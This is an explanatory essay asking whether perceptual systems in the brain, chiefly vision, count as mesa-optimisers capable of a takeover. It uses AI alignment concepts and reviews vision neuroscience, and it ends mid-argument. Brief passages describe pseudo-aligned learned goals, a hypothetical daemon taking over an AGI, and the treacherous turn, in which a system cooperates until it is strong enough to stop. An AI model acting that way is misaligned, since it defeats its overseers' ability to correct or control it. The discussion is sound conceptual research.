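# Do perceptual systems in the human brain act as optimisers that could attempt a takeover?

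## What would it mean for part of the brain to be an optimiser or to attempt a takeover?

The idea that part of a brain could be an optimiser and attempt a takeover comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make artificial systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Alignment researchers worry that a learning process searching for a system that does well at a task may select one with a goal of its own, which coincided with success at the task only while the learning lasted. Natural selection and learning within a lifetime, two processes of roughly this kind, produced the human brain, so we can ask whether any part of it pursues a goal of its own and whether that part could take control of the rest.

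Vision is a useful example because neuroscientists understand it better than almost any other part of the brain, and because people who disagree about AI have used it in their arguments. Some find it reassuring, since it is a very capable learned system that it would be odd to suspect of plotting. Others agree about vision but look for possible takeovers in the more abstract parts of the mind, and a few have proposed that in disorders such as anorexia, a part of the mind has succeeded in taking over. Richard Ngo's *Technical AGI safety research outside AI* (2019), a list of research questions for people in other disciplines, has no entry on perception. Its closest question is what we can learn from the range of human motivational systems, including the variation that brain disorders cause.

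A lot of the disagreement is about words. On a loose enough reading of "optimiser", a kidney is one.

### Optimised things and optimisers

Most of the later argument relies on definitions from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally among candidates (outputs, plans, strategies or the like) for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". An objective function is a rule that gives every candidate a score. A system therefore counts as an optimiser only if it searches and scores candidates internally, and its effects on the world don't establish whether it does.

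Hubinger and colleagues use a bottle cap to illustrate the difference between an optimiser and something that has been optimised. A cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't compare alternatives. Its designer was the optimiser, who went through possible shapes until one held water. They treat neural networks that classify images like the cap, because training gives the networks a low error rate but they generally don't run a search of their own when they label a picture. This is some reason to doubt that the visual system is an optimiser, since labelling what is in front of the eyes is a large part of its work, but brains may not do this the way those networks do.

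Training can also produce a system that itself does search. For example, a network might predict the results of several plans and pick the plan with the best prediction. The learning process is then called the base optimiser, and the criterion it uses to pick between systems is the base objective. The system it has found is a mesa-optimiser (*mesa* is Greek for "below", as the opposite of *meta*), and the criterion that system uses to pick between its own candidates is the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever goal produced good scores during training, and nobody writes it down.

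A toy case shows how the two objectives can differ. Suppose a system learns to get through mazes and is rewarded for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn identical rewards, so the rewards do not distinguish between them. If the doors in later mazes are blue and some other objects are red, a system with the first goal will head for the blue door, while one with the second will reach the red objects just as skilfully. Hubinger and colleagues call the red-seeker pseudo-aligned. They use "inner alignment" for agreement between the base objective and the mesa-objective, and "outer alignment" for agreement between the base objective and what the programmers wanted. Outer alignment has no obvious counterpart in a brain, because no programmer chose what natural selection selects for.

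An older term for much the same thing is "optimisation daemon". Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, uses it for what results when heavy optimisation pressure turns a system into an optimiser, especially one that is more powerful than the process that made it or at odds with it. Humans, for example, are daemons of natural selection. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* traces a similar idea to a mailing-list message that Wei Dai wrote in December 2003, and dates Arbital's entry to about 2016. Hubinger and colleagues hoped people would stop using the word because they thought its origin in discussions of humans and evolution misled people into picturing something humanlike. People now use it mostly when the inner goal conflicts with the outer one.

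"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses "mesa-optimizer" to mean a whole network that runs a search, not a subsystem or a small agent that emerges inside it. By analogy, natural selection produced a brain that optimises, but this doesn't show that any part of the brain does. To show that a part is a mesa-optimiser, one has to show that some process shaped it against a criterion, and that the part itself searches through options and scores them. Visual cortex plausibly meets the first condition, because its connections change with experience, but the second is much harder to show.

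### The two base optimisers

Natural selection is the slow optimiser. To a first approximation, it optimises organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, the number of copies of their genes that they leave behind, including copies carried by relatives. For most of the history of life, it worked by building in fixed responses. *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of an organism with a light-detecting cell and a rule to grow towards the light. More complicated animals evolved drives like hunger and found their own ways to satisfy them. Natural selection built hunger into humans, for example, but people worked out for themselves that they could satisfy it by opening a fridge and eating some cheese.

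Learning within a lifetime is much faster than natural selection, and it works on the synapses of one individual. *Inner alignment in the brain* uses this distinction to divide the brain into two parts. The first is the hypothalamus and brainstem, which are old structures deep in the brain. The second is nearly everything else, including the cortex and cerebellum, which the post treats as a single system that learns from scratch. The claim that it learns from scratch is open to doubt, especially for vision, but the division makes the structure of the problem clear. If the division is even roughly right, natural selection shaped the cortex indirectly, by providing a learning algorithm and some of the signals that train it.

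So "misaligned" has two meanings, and the same act can be misaligned in one sense but not the other. Relative to natural selection, a couple who use contraception are misaligned, because they get the pleasure without reproducing. Hubinger and colleagues use the decision not to have children as their own illustration, though they say the evolutionary analogy is evocative and won't survive intense scrutiny. Relative to lifetime learning, the same couple may be well aligned, because they got the reward. Someone who refuses a drug that she knows she would enjoy enormously is misaligned with her lifetime objective, because her reward system would have scored the drug very high, but refusing is probably better for her genes. A remark in the discussion of Byrnes's *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”* (2020) suggests that the nearest thing to full alignment with one's own reward signal is hedonism,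 a standing wish for whatever the deeper brain rewards. Few people live like that, so by this standard some misalignment between a person and her reward system is normal.

The same ambiguity affects perception. Suppose that experience trains visual cortex to predict its own input. A visual system that predicted the image very well but treated a snake in the grass no differently from a stick would do well by its training objective and badly by natural selection. One that classed every third stick as a snake would do badly by its training objective and well by natural selection, as long as missing a snake is more harmful than jumping needlessly. Anyone who calls the visual system misaligned therefore has to say which objective it fails to follow, and evidence of perceptual error or bias isn't enough to identify that objective.

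### What counts as having a goal

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah has objected that human beings may not meet the definition that requires search and an explicit objective, since presumably no part of the brain stores a single objective function that the rest works to maximise. He also objects that a system can go wrong in the way people fear without doing any search. A small network that has to collect keys to open chests can learn simply to head for the nearest key. It considers no alternatives, but from outside it is indistinguishable from a system that maximises keys. If the worry is about capable behaviour that serves the wrong end, Shah thinks search and an explicit objective are the wrong things to look for.

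People do seem to search when they plan. Someone working out a route home around a closed road compares several routes, so something in the brain must rank them. The ranking may draw on a mix of values that shifts with hunger and mood, but it is still a score. Humans fail the test if "explicitly represented" requires one master function. If it requires only that a score exist somewhere in the brain when the options are compared, they pass while planning but not while brushing their teeth. This weaker reading is the sensible one to apply to parts of a brain, because a test that even a whole person fails can't reveal much about her visual cortex.

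On either reading, a thermostat is not an optimiser. It may well store an explicit target, such as 20 degrees, but it has no candidates to choose between. It compares a single reading with the target and switches the boiler on or off. A conventional chess program clearly qualifies, because it generates thousands of lines of play, scores each resulting position and picks the move that leads to the best one.

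Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control* (2019), objects that a definition of this sort covers only half of what people mean by optimisation. He calls that half selection. A selection process can try any candidate, gets feedback on each, and can discard all but the last. He calls the other half control, and his model for it is a heat-seeking missile, which travels only one path. It can't undo a turn after seeing the result, and every move changes which moves remain. By this distinction, the thermostat is purely a controller. The chess program is also a controller, since it can't retract a move in a real game, but it uses selection to choose each move, by searching before it plays. Demski observes that this is the best known way to build a very powerful controller.

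Demski puts plants in between, because they behave like extremely complicated thermostats. A plant doesn't store a target anywhere, yet it achieves intricate things in intricate surroundings. He suspects that systems become agent-like somewhere before the point at which search appears. Counting controllers as optimisers makes optimisation harder to assess objectively. A selection process has a given list of candidates and a given score, so an observer can measure how much better the output is than a random pick. With a controller, the observer has to imagine what else it might have done, and often has to guess what it was for. Demski isn't sure that the distinction between selection and control sorts objects at all. He thinks it may sort ways of analysing them, and says at the end of the post that he is still somewhat confused about it.

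The philosopher Daniel Dennett attributed goals to a system without looking at its internal mechanism. Taking what he called the intentional stance means assuming that a thing has beliefs and desires, and that it will do what serves its desires given its beliefs. If this predicts its behaviour well, and better than other methods could, then it has goals in the only sense Dennett thought worth having. His standard example was a chess program. Nobody can predict its next move by tracing the current through its chips, but anyone who knows the game can predict that it will not give away its queen for nothing. The stance also works on a thermostat ("it wants 20 degrees and believes it is 17"), but it saves no effort there because the wiring diagram gives the same prediction. For an inert object, the stance adds nothing. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about their bottle cap example,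 which one can always credit with the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, without learning anything by doing so.

Parts of the brain very easily qualify for the intentional stance. Vision scientists take this stance all the time without meaning that the visual system has ambitions. For example, they write that it "assumes" light comes from above, and this assumption does predict which shaded discs look like bumps and which look like dents.

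In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues offer a test that is closer to an experiment. Roughly, an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose an ordinary thermostat is connected to an air conditioner instead of a boiler, so that its "on" signal now cools the room. On a cold morning the thermostat keeps sending "on" even as the room gets colder, so it fails the test. But the result depends on what one includes in the system. The thermostat and the engineer who looks after it pass when taken together, because the engineer will rewire it.

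The chess program is a more useful example. If the rules change so that pawns capture straight ahead, and the change is entered in the part of the program that lists legal moves, the search finds different moves on the next turn. A second program that relies on a huge table of good replies copied from the first would play identically under the old rules, but would keep giving the old replies under the new ones. It is hard to distinguish the two programs with Dennett's test while the rules stay the same, but Kenton's test distinguishes them immediately. The table could be retrained on millions of games played under the new rules, but then the system that adapts, and therefore pursues a goal, is the table together with its training process. This problem is common in brains because their parts never stop learning. A part that adjusts immediately to new consequences is a candidate for having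 a goal. If it adjusts only after days of error signals, the process that adjusts it is the better candidate.

### Takeover, runaway and competition

Arbital describes a hypothetical case in which a daemon suddenly takes over an artificial general intelligence. The daemon's goal is to maximise something that used to correlate with the amount of available memory. Applying the idea of a takeover to a brain requires a tighter definition. A takeover occurs when a part gains lasting control of what the whole does, as a means to the part's own goal.

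The word "lasting" excludes everyday cases. A bang behind someone turns her head before she has decided anything, but whatever controlled her neck gives it up within a second or so. "As a means" requires that the part gain control *because* control would serve its goal. Some of the candidates it compares must give it more influence over the body, and they must score higher for that reason. An attempted takeover is the same except that the part doesn't gain lasting control. A part with no search inside therefore can't attempt a takeover, whatever damage it does. That is a good reason to keep the strict sense of "optimiser" for this question, even if Shah and Demski are right that it is too narrow for others. Demski draws a similar line among daemons. One that works like a thermostat or a plant could still push hard in a bad direction, but it couldn't plan a treacherous turn, in which a system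 cooperates until it is strong enough to stop.

Unplanned damage is common in the body. Scratching an itch inflames the skin, which makes it itch more. In a seizure, overexcited neurons excite their neighbours, and the discharge can drive every limb for a minute or two. Both are runaway processes, which strengthen their own causes but represent no goal. Even so, a seizure comes closer to controlling the whole person than most daemons in the literature.

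A runaway process can look like a takeover from outside, particularly if it lasts for years, but the two should respond differently to an obstacle. If mittens, for instance, break one link in an itch-scratch loop, the loop dies down. An optimiser that is blocked on one route to its goal should find another, perhaps one it has never used before. This is Kenton's test again, but it is harder to run on a patient than on a thermostat. The patient's whole brain is available to find detours, so a detour shows only that some part of the brain can search, which may not be the part being tested.

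Neurons and cortical areas compete for territory throughout life, but gaining territory is different from gaining control of behaviour. *Dennett on the selfish neuron, etc* reproduces Dennett's account of an experiment in which the neuroscientist Mike Merzenich sutured a monkey's fingers together. The monkey no longer needed to represent the two digits separately, so the cortical regions that had represented them soon shrank, and the tissue became available for other uses. When the sutures came out, the regions returned to roughly their old size. Some patch of cortex gained tissue, but it gained no control over where the monkey went or what it ate, and nothing in the account requires any patch to have represented the prospect of gaining tissue.

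### The visual pathway

Asking these questions about vision requires specifying which part of the visual system is meant. Light falls on the retina, a thin sheet of neural tissue at the back of the eye. Around a hundred million receptor cells there pass signals through intermediate layers to about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Most of the fibres end in the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station in the thalamus, a structure near the centre of the brain that handles most sensory signals. From there the signals go to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head.

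A cell in V1 responds only to a small patch of the visual field, its receptive field, and only to simple features within it, such as an edge at a particular angle. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found this by recording from single cells in anaesthetised cats and monkeys. Cells in later visual areas have larger receptive fields and respond to more complex features.

The visual pathway divides into two streams after V1. The ventral stream runs forward into the temporal lobe and supports recognition. In humans it includes regions that respond selectively to faces, bodies, scenes or written words, and damage to it can leave a person unable to recognise faces. The dorsal stream runs up into the parietal lobe and guides action. The best-known evidence for the split comes from a patient whom Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues described in 1991. She could reach out and grasp objects accurately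 although she could not perceive their shape. The streams are not completely separate, and they exchange signals.

About a tenth of the fibres from the retina bypass all of this and go to the superior colliculus, a structure on the roof of the midbrain that holds a map of the visual field and sends out signals that turn the eyes and head. It also receives input from the cortex. The superior colliculus is the obvious candidate for a part of the visual system that could direct behaviour, because it is only a few synapses from a muscle. The ventral stream is much further away, and its output has to pass through memory, valuation and decision before it can affect movement.

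The boundary between the visual system and higher brain areas is also blurred. Fibres run backwards at nearly every stage of the visual pathway, and attention, expectation, emotion and past reward all change how cells in visual cortex respond. Activity in V1 depends partly on the prefrontal cortex. If a visual area appeared to pursue a goal, we would have to check that the goal had not come from a higher area.

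### Reward and the two kinds of control

Reward learning comes into the question twice: as one of the processes that might shape a part of the brain, and as the likeliest source of goals. The central quantity is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward that arrives and the reward the brain expected:

δ = r − V

Here r is the reward received and V is the reward predicted. Learning moves the prediction a fraction α of the way towards the reward received, so the new V is the old V plus αδ. Suppose a light is followed by a drop of juice worth 1, and α is 0.5. On the first trial V is 0, the error δ is 1, and V rises to 0.5. On the second the error is 0.5 and V rises to 0.75, and on the third V reaches 0.875. The juice is the same each time, but the error shrinks, so V changes less with each trial. If the juice then fails to come, the error is −0.875 and V falls.

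A slightly longer formula deals with events that unfold in time:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) is the value of the present situation, V(next) is the value of the next one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. The error now includes changes in expected reward as well as reward itself. When the light comes on unexpectedly, there is no juice yet, so r is 0, but the expected value rises from zero, so δ is positive. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found this pattern in dopamine neurons of the monkey midbrain. The neurons fired at unexpected juice. After training they fired at the cue and no longer at the juice, and when the juice failed to arrive, they briefly stopped firing at the moment it was due. These neurons send their fibres most densely to the striatum, a structure below the cortex that helps to select actions, and to the frontal lobes.

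A prediction error is a teaching signal, not a goal. A system trained by this signal might simply repeat what was rewarded before, which psychologists call habitual control, or it might come to represent outcomes and choose by them, which they call goal-directed control. To tell the two apart, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson taught rats in the early 1980s to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets repellent by pairing them with a drug that causes nausea. They later gave the rats the lever without any pellets, so that the rats could not learn anything new about what pressing led to. Rats with moderate training pressed less, so they must have connected the lever with the pellet and the pellet with feeling sick, which makes their behaviour goal-directed. In further work by Adams, rats that had pressed the lever many more times kept pressing for food they no longer wanted.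 Experimenters have found it harder to produce habits in people just by giving them more practice.

A habit is like the table of chess replies, because learning has optimised it and it looks purposeful as long as the world stays the same. Goal-directed control is the nearest thing in a brain to the program that searches. In a companion experiment, the experimenter starts delivering pellets whether or not the rat presses the lever, and watches whether it stops pressing. This tests whether the rat changes its behaviour when its actions have different effects, auestion that *Discovering Agents* put in general form a few decades later. A visual area influences where the eyes go next and what the rest of the brain takes to be out there, so the equivalent experiment has to change the consequences of looking somewhere.

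## Does the visual system search for anything when it sees?

To pass the strict test for an optimiser, the visual system would have to compare candidates and score them while someone is looking at a scene. Neuroscientists have two main accounts of what happens in the fraction of a second it takes to recognise an object. On the filter account, signals run once through a fixed series of feature detectors, and the activity of the last ones identifies the object. On the settling account, the visual system starts with a rough interpretation and keeps revising it until it fits the signals from the eyes. A filter doesn't search, but settling might be a form of search, so the answer depends on how much of vision works by settling and how the visual system makes its revisions.

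### Recognition as one pass through a filter

The filter account gets most of its support from artificial neural networks that label photographs. Each layer applies a set of small pattern detectors across the image and passes the results to the next layer. Early layers respond to edges and later ones to more complicated shapes, much as V1 and the areas after it do. Signals travel only forwards, and the network processes every image in the same number of steps.

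Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, tested this resemblance. They recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of monkeys, the last stage of the ventral stream, using 5,760 images of objects such as boats, chairs and faces. The objects varied in position, size and angle and appeared on unrelated backgrounds. The researchers then ran thousands of networks on the same images and measured how well each sorted the objects into categories and how well it predicted the neurons' responses. For each neuron, they found the weighted sum of network outputs that best matched its responses to some of the images, then checked that sum against its responses to others. Networks that sorted objects better also predicted neural responses better. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with random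 settings and 0.78 among networks tuned for sorting without any neural data.

They then built a deeper network that recognised objects as accurately as a classifier applied to the IT recordings. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance (the part of a neuron's variation between images that isn't noise), nearly double the figure for the best earlier models. A hypothetical model given the correct category for every image predicted the responses clearly less well, so the network's match to the neurons can't come merely from both distinguishing object categories.

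This is good evidence that some process optimised IT for recognising objects, in the way that a designer optimised the bottle cap. It is much weaker evidence about whether IT searches, because Yamins and colleagues tested only feedforward networks and compared them with each neuron's average response to an image, which hides any change over time.

Bigger networks still don't fully match neural responses in the visual system. Abdülkadir Gökce and Martin Schrimpf, in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2025), compared more than 600 networks that differed in size and training data. As the networks grew, their behaviour kept getting closer to that of primates, but their match to neural responses levelled off. The match also varies between brain areas. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*,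 networks trained on many different tasks predicted responses in V1 better than in V4, an area midway along the ventral stream.

Recurrence may be part of what these networks lack. Recurrent connections run back to earlier areas or sideways within an area, and according to *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, every forward connection in the ventral stream has at least one alongside it. The settling account offers a possible function for these connections.

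### Sparse coding

One of the simplest mathematical versions of settling comes from Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, which appeared in 1996. They treated an image as a sum of features, where each feature φᵢ is multiplied by the activity aᵢ of the unit that stands for it. Adding up all the aᵢφᵢ gives the network's reconstruction of the image. The activities should then make this cost as small as possible:

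E = (squared difference between image and reconstruction) + λ Σ S(aᵢ)

The squared difference grows when the reconstruction leaves something out. The other term is a penalty on activity, where S can be the absolute value, for instance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The total is low when a few active units reproduce the image well, which is why the method is called "sparse coding".

For each image, the model lowers this cost by adjusting the activities until they settle, while the features stay fixed. Over many images, it also gradually changes the features to lower the average cost. Olshausen and Field trained 192 features on small patches of landscape photographs, and after about 400,000 presentations nearly all of them had become short edges with a particular position, angle and scale. These edges closely resembled the receptive fields of cells in V1.

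A version with one input and two features is small enough to work through by hand. Let the input be 1.0. Feature A has a weight of 1.0 and feature B has a weight of 0.8, so the reconstruction is A's activity plus 0.8 times B's. The residual is whatever part of the input the reconstruction misses. The cost is half the squared residual, plus 0.1 times the sum of the absolute activities. If both activities start at 0.5, they change like this:

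| Stage | Activity of A | Activity of B | Residual | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.105 |
| Partway | about 0.69 | 0.25 | about 0.11 | about 0.100 |
| Settled | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.095 |

At the start, the residual pushes A up by 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1, and the penalty on activity pushes it down by the same amount, so A stays where it is. The residual pushes B up by only 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, which is less than the penalty, so B begins to fall. That leaves more of the input unexplained, and A rises to cover it. The process stops when B is silent, even though B fits the input quite well. B still receives a drive of 0.8 from the input, but A now inhibits it by 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the remaining 0.08 can't overcome the penalty of 0.1.

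If we delete A, B recovers and settles at about 1.09. The loss is then about 0.117, the lowest the network can reach without A.

The edge-shaped features that made sparse coding famous are poor evidence that V1 settles in this way. Networks trained only to label photographs also learn edge detectors in their first layer, and they don't settle. Another rival is temporal prediction, in which a model learns to predict its next input from recent input. In *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway*, a model of this type predicted V1 responses to natural films at least as well as sparse coding, predictive coding and image-labelling models. In *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction*, a version with recurrent connections captured the response properties of visual cortical neurons better than the alternatives. Since several quite different objectives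 lead to something like V1, resemblance alone can't establish which of them shaped V1, let alone whether V1 works towards any of them while a person is looking at something.

### Predictive coding and its tests

In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed a version of settling that makes more specific claims about wiring. In their model, each visual area predicts the activity of the area below it and sends the prediction down through feedback connections. The lower area subtracts the prediction from what is actually there and sends only the error back up, where it corrects the estimate. In the simplest case, and leaving out terms that work like the charge for activity, the cost at one level is:

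E = (1/σ²)(I − Ur)² + (1/τ²)(r − p)²

I is the input from below, r is the level's current estimate, and U is a set of learned weights that turns the estimate into a prediction of the input. p is the prediction of r from the level above. σ² and τ² measure how noisy each comparison is, so errors from a noisier comparison count for less. Suppose I and U are both 1 and p is 0.6. If the two comparisons are equally noisy, the estimate settles halfway between I and p, at 0.8. If σ² is three times as large as τ², it settles at 0.7, closer to p.

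Rao and Ballard used the model to explain endstopping, an old puzzle about V1. Some cells there respond strongly to a short bar but stop responding when the bar extends beyond their receptive field. In natural scenes, a short piece of edge usually belongs to a longer one. A model trained on photographs therefore predicts the middle of a long bar well, and the neurons that carry its errors respond weakly. An isolated short bar is harder to predict, so they respond strongly. Of the model's 32 error neurons, 28 showed endstopping, and 23 of those lost it when Rao and Ballard switched off the feedback.

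Recordings from monkeys offer some support. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* (2018) examined areas that respond to faces. About 30 milliseconds after their first response, neurons at intermediate stages responded less to face parts in their normal arrangement than in odd ones, while neurons at a higher stage kept responding more to the normal arrangement. A simple forward pass doesn't produce this reversal, but it would occur if a higher area recognised the face and cancelled the activity it could predict in the lower areas.

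Other recordings fit less well. In 2024, Jacob Westerberg, André Bastos and colleagues reported an experiment in which mice and monkeys got used to a repeating sequence of identical patterns that always ended with a different one. The odd pattern was by then predictable, yet it still produced a strong response in visual cortex. When the sequence instead ended with one more repeat, the real surprise, early visual areas showed little response to the surprise, which registered in higher areas. Early visual cortex seems here to have responded to change from the recent past, which a neuron can detect without predicting anything if its response weakens with repetition.

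Feedback can also strengthen a response that it should cancel under predictive coding. *Early Visual Cortex as a Multiscale Cognitive Blackboard* (Roelfsema and de Lange, 2016) describes what happens in V1 when a monkey sees a square made of lines that slope differently from the lines around it. V1 registers the lines after about 40 milliseconds and the edges of the square after about 65. At about 95 milliseconds, feedback from higher areas raises activity across the whole interior of the square. The increase is especially strong in the superficial layers of cortex, where Rao and Ballard placed the error cells, which are the cells that should fall silent. This counts against the reply that the more active cells are the ones that hold estimates. A defender of predictive coding could say that attention turns up the error cells, but a theory that allows feedback to move responses in either direction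 is difficult to test. Predictive coding probably describes some of what feedback does, but the evidence doesn't support it as a general account of visual cortex.

### Images that take longer

There is good evidence that recognition sometimes needs more than one pass. Kar et al. (2019) looked for images that monkeys and people recognise easily but an artificial network with no recurrence does not. Out of 1,320 images, they found 266 on which monkeys did much better than AlexNet, an eight-layer network, and 149 on which the two did about equally well. They then recorded from 424 sites in the IT cortex of two monkeys and tested, for every 10-millisecond slice, whether a simple classifier could identify the object from the neural activity as accurately as the monkey could.

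Objects became identifiable from activity in the monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex after a median of 115 milliseconds for images that AlexNet could recognise and 145 for the others. IT neurons began responding to both sets at almost exactly the same time, so a later start doesn't explain the difference. The delay remained when Kar et al. matched the images for contrast and other basic properties, and when the monkeys viewed them without having to make a choice. AlexNet predicted 44% of the explainable variance in the early IT response but under 20% later, around the time the objects in the harder images became identifiable.

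In another test, a scrambled picture, thought to interrupt recurrent processing, followed each image. When images appeared for 34 to 167 milliseconds, the scrambled picture reduced performance more on those that were difficult for AlexNet than on the others. This difference disappeared at 267 milliseconds, as expected if the extra processing had finished by then.

Evidence from humans supports this too. In *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, which combined EEG with brain imaging, recurrent activity first changed early visual cortex and then a later object area, where it shifted the representation towards more complex features. But a single forward sweep of activity seems mostly sufficient for recognising clearly visible objects. *Beyond core object recognition* describes recurrence as necessary mainly in harder conditions, such as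 when one object partly hides another.

However, the visual system could need more steps without searching for anything. Kar et al. found that networks with more than 20 layers predicted the late IT responses better than AlexNet did, and so did a shallow network with recurrent connections. A recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps is equivalent to a deeper network that runs forwards once and uses the same weights in several layers. The visual system might therefore use the extra 30 milliseconds to settle on an interpretation that scores well on some objective, or it might just do a few more rounds of filtering.

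Some visual tasks involve a slower step-by-step procedure. Roelfsema and de Lange give the example of working out which of two tangled cables belongs to a hair dryer. People take longer when the cable is longer, and in monkeys doing a similar task, raised activity spreads along the curve's representation in V1 at roughly 50 milliseconds per receptive field. This looks more like a search than anything in ordinary recognition, but the experimenter, not the visual system, sets the goal by rewarding the monkey for finding the end of a particular curve. When a monkey makes a mistake, activity for the wrong curve appears first in the frontal eye fields, a region of the frontal lobe that helps to plan eye movements, and more than 100 milliseconds later in visual cortex.

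### Binocular rivalry

If each eye sees a different picture, such as a face in one and a house in the other, people usually see the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again, rather than a mixture. The pictures don't change, and a pure filter would give the same output for as long as its input stayed the same, so the visual system's output must also depend on its own recent state. A common explanation is that the neurons for each picture inhibit those for the other, and the active ones gradually tire until the suppressed ones become active again. In the worked example, B would return in the same way if A tired enough.

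Brain imaging shows that frontal and parietal regions involved in decisions become active when perception changes. This seemed to suggest that some higher area decides when to switch, but noticing a change and reporting it might activate the same regions. Naber and Brascamp (2015) explain in *Is the Frontal Lobe Involved in Conscious Perception?* that the frontal response shrinks considerably when people watch the switches without reporting them.

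In *Negligible fronto-parietal BOLD activity accompanying unreportable switches in bistable perception* (2015), Brascamp, Blake and Knapen made perceptual switches impossible to report. They showed each eye a different pattern of dots, but the patterns were so alike that participants didn't notice when their perception switched between them. The frontal and parietal response almost disappeared. The researchers concluded that this activity is normally a result of a switch rather than its cause, and that the brain can select among alternatives outside its executive systems. In the university's press release, which PsyPost published as *Neuroscientist discovers brain’s visual cortex makes it own decisions* (2015), Brascamp said the visual system can do "something akin to choosing".

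Later work complicates this. Magnetic stimulation of the scalp can temporarily disturb the cortex beneath it, so it tests cause more directly than imaging does. *Parietal theta burst TMS does not modulate bistable perception* reports no effect from stimulating parietal cortex, but it also reviews two experiments that did find a causal role for the prefrontal cortex. In one of them, stimulation slowed the alternations. *Feedback information transfer in the human brain reflects bistable perception* links the content of perception to signals travelling back down the visual hierarchy, even when participants don't have to report anything. Visual cortex can probably switch without signals from higher areas, but the frontal lobes can influence how often it does.

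Even if visual cortex switches between the face and the house entirely by itself, "choosing" overstates what it does. The usual explanation is that perception switches from the face to the house because the neurons for the face become less responsive as they keep firing. This doesn't require anything to compare the two interpretations and find that the house is now the better one.

### Is settling a kind of search?

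The answer depends first on what counts as a candidate. A settling network passes through many states, and the later ones generally score better, but it holds only one state at a time. In the worked example, the network makes small changes to its current state in whichever direction improves the score, without ever comparing "mostly A" with "mostly B". Unlike Demski's heat-seeking missile, it can revise its estimate before the outside world has changed. If we call any such process a search, settling passes this half of the test, though only just.

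It does worse on the requirement that the system represent an objective. Nothing in the worked example stores the number 0.105 or 0.095. Each unit adds up its drive from the input, the inhibition from the other unit and the penalty for being active, and changes its activity accordingly. We wrote down the cost to explain where these changes lead. Olshausen and Field likewise constructed a cost function and derived from it equations that each unit could follow locally.

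A cost function of this kind is also easy to find. In the 1980s, John Hopfield showed that if the units in a network influence each other equally in both directions, then under fairly general conditions the network settles without ever raising a quantity he called energy. Such a network can therefore be described as minimising energy, whether or not anyone designed it to. A system can minimise a quantity without representing it, as a soap film does with its surface area.

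Predictive coding comes closer, because its error neurons would signal one part of the cost function. If recordings conclusively identified these neurons, and silencing them stopped the brain from revising its estimates, we could fairly say that the visual system represents how far off its predictions are. But a thermostat also has an error signal, and it isn't an optimiser. An error signal can guide a single estimate without being used to rank alternatives.

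Settling also fails Kenton's test of changed consequences. The network adapts to damage, since B takes over when A is deleted, but it would not adapt if activity in A began to harm another part of the body. The equations have no term for that harm, so A would still settle at 0.9 until a slower learning process changed its connections. As with the table of chess replies, the learning process is therefore the better candidate for having a goal.

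The minimised quantity can be interpreted in two ways. Taken literally, it concerns only the system's own signals, since the residual is the difference between activity that arrives from the eyes and activity that the network generates. A picture of an apple that sent the eyes exactly the same light as a real apple would produce the same value. The quantity can also be read as part of an estimate of facts about the world. Rao and Ballard derived their equations by asking which hidden causes, such as shapes and surfaces, were most probable given the image, and Olshausen and Field note that the penalty on activity can represent prior beliefs about how often each feature occurs. The mathematics is the same under both interpretations, so it doesn't determine which is right. The signals are connected to the world because the network learned its features from real scenes, in which a small residual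 usually goes with a correct interpretation.

In all of these models the input stays fixed while the activities settle, so they can reduce the quantity they minimise only by changing their interpretation of the image. No interpretation scores better for giving visual cortex more control over what the person does. A system that could also move the eyes might in principle reduce the same quantity by staring at a blank wall, which is the start of what philosophers call the dark room problem.

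## What trains the visual system, and does it gain anything by misreporting?

The settling models don't favour pleasant interpretations over unpleasant ones, because they select interpretations only by how well they fit the image and some assumptions about what images usually contain. A real visual system also has a training signal that changes its connections over days and years, and the wrong signal could favour pleasant interpretations. If visual cortex were rewarded for the scenes it displayed, it could get more reward by displaying feasts and friendly faces. If it instead learned by predicting its next input, that input would correct its errors.

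Seeing juice doesn't quench a monkey's thirst, though. Real rewards depend mostly on what the animal does, so perceptual errors tend to reduce them. Suppose a monkey picks every fruit that its visual system labels ripe. A ripe fruit is worth 1, an unripe one is worth -1, and leaving a fruit alone earns 0. If half the fruits are ripe, labelling everything ripe earns an average of 0 per fruit and labelling accurately earns 0.5, so rewards of this kind train the visual system to be accurate.

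Training on reward and training on prediction teach different things when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose a monkey gains 1 by picking a ripe fruit and loses only 0.1 by picking an unripe one, and a fruit seen in poor light has a 20% chance of being ripe. Picking it is worth 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12 on average, so a visual system trained only on reward will learn to label it ripe. One trained on prediction will represent it as probably unripe, and another part of the brain will decide to pick it anyway. The monkey picks the fruit in both cases, so the false label harms it only if it needs the same information for something else, such as judging whether the tree will have food next week.

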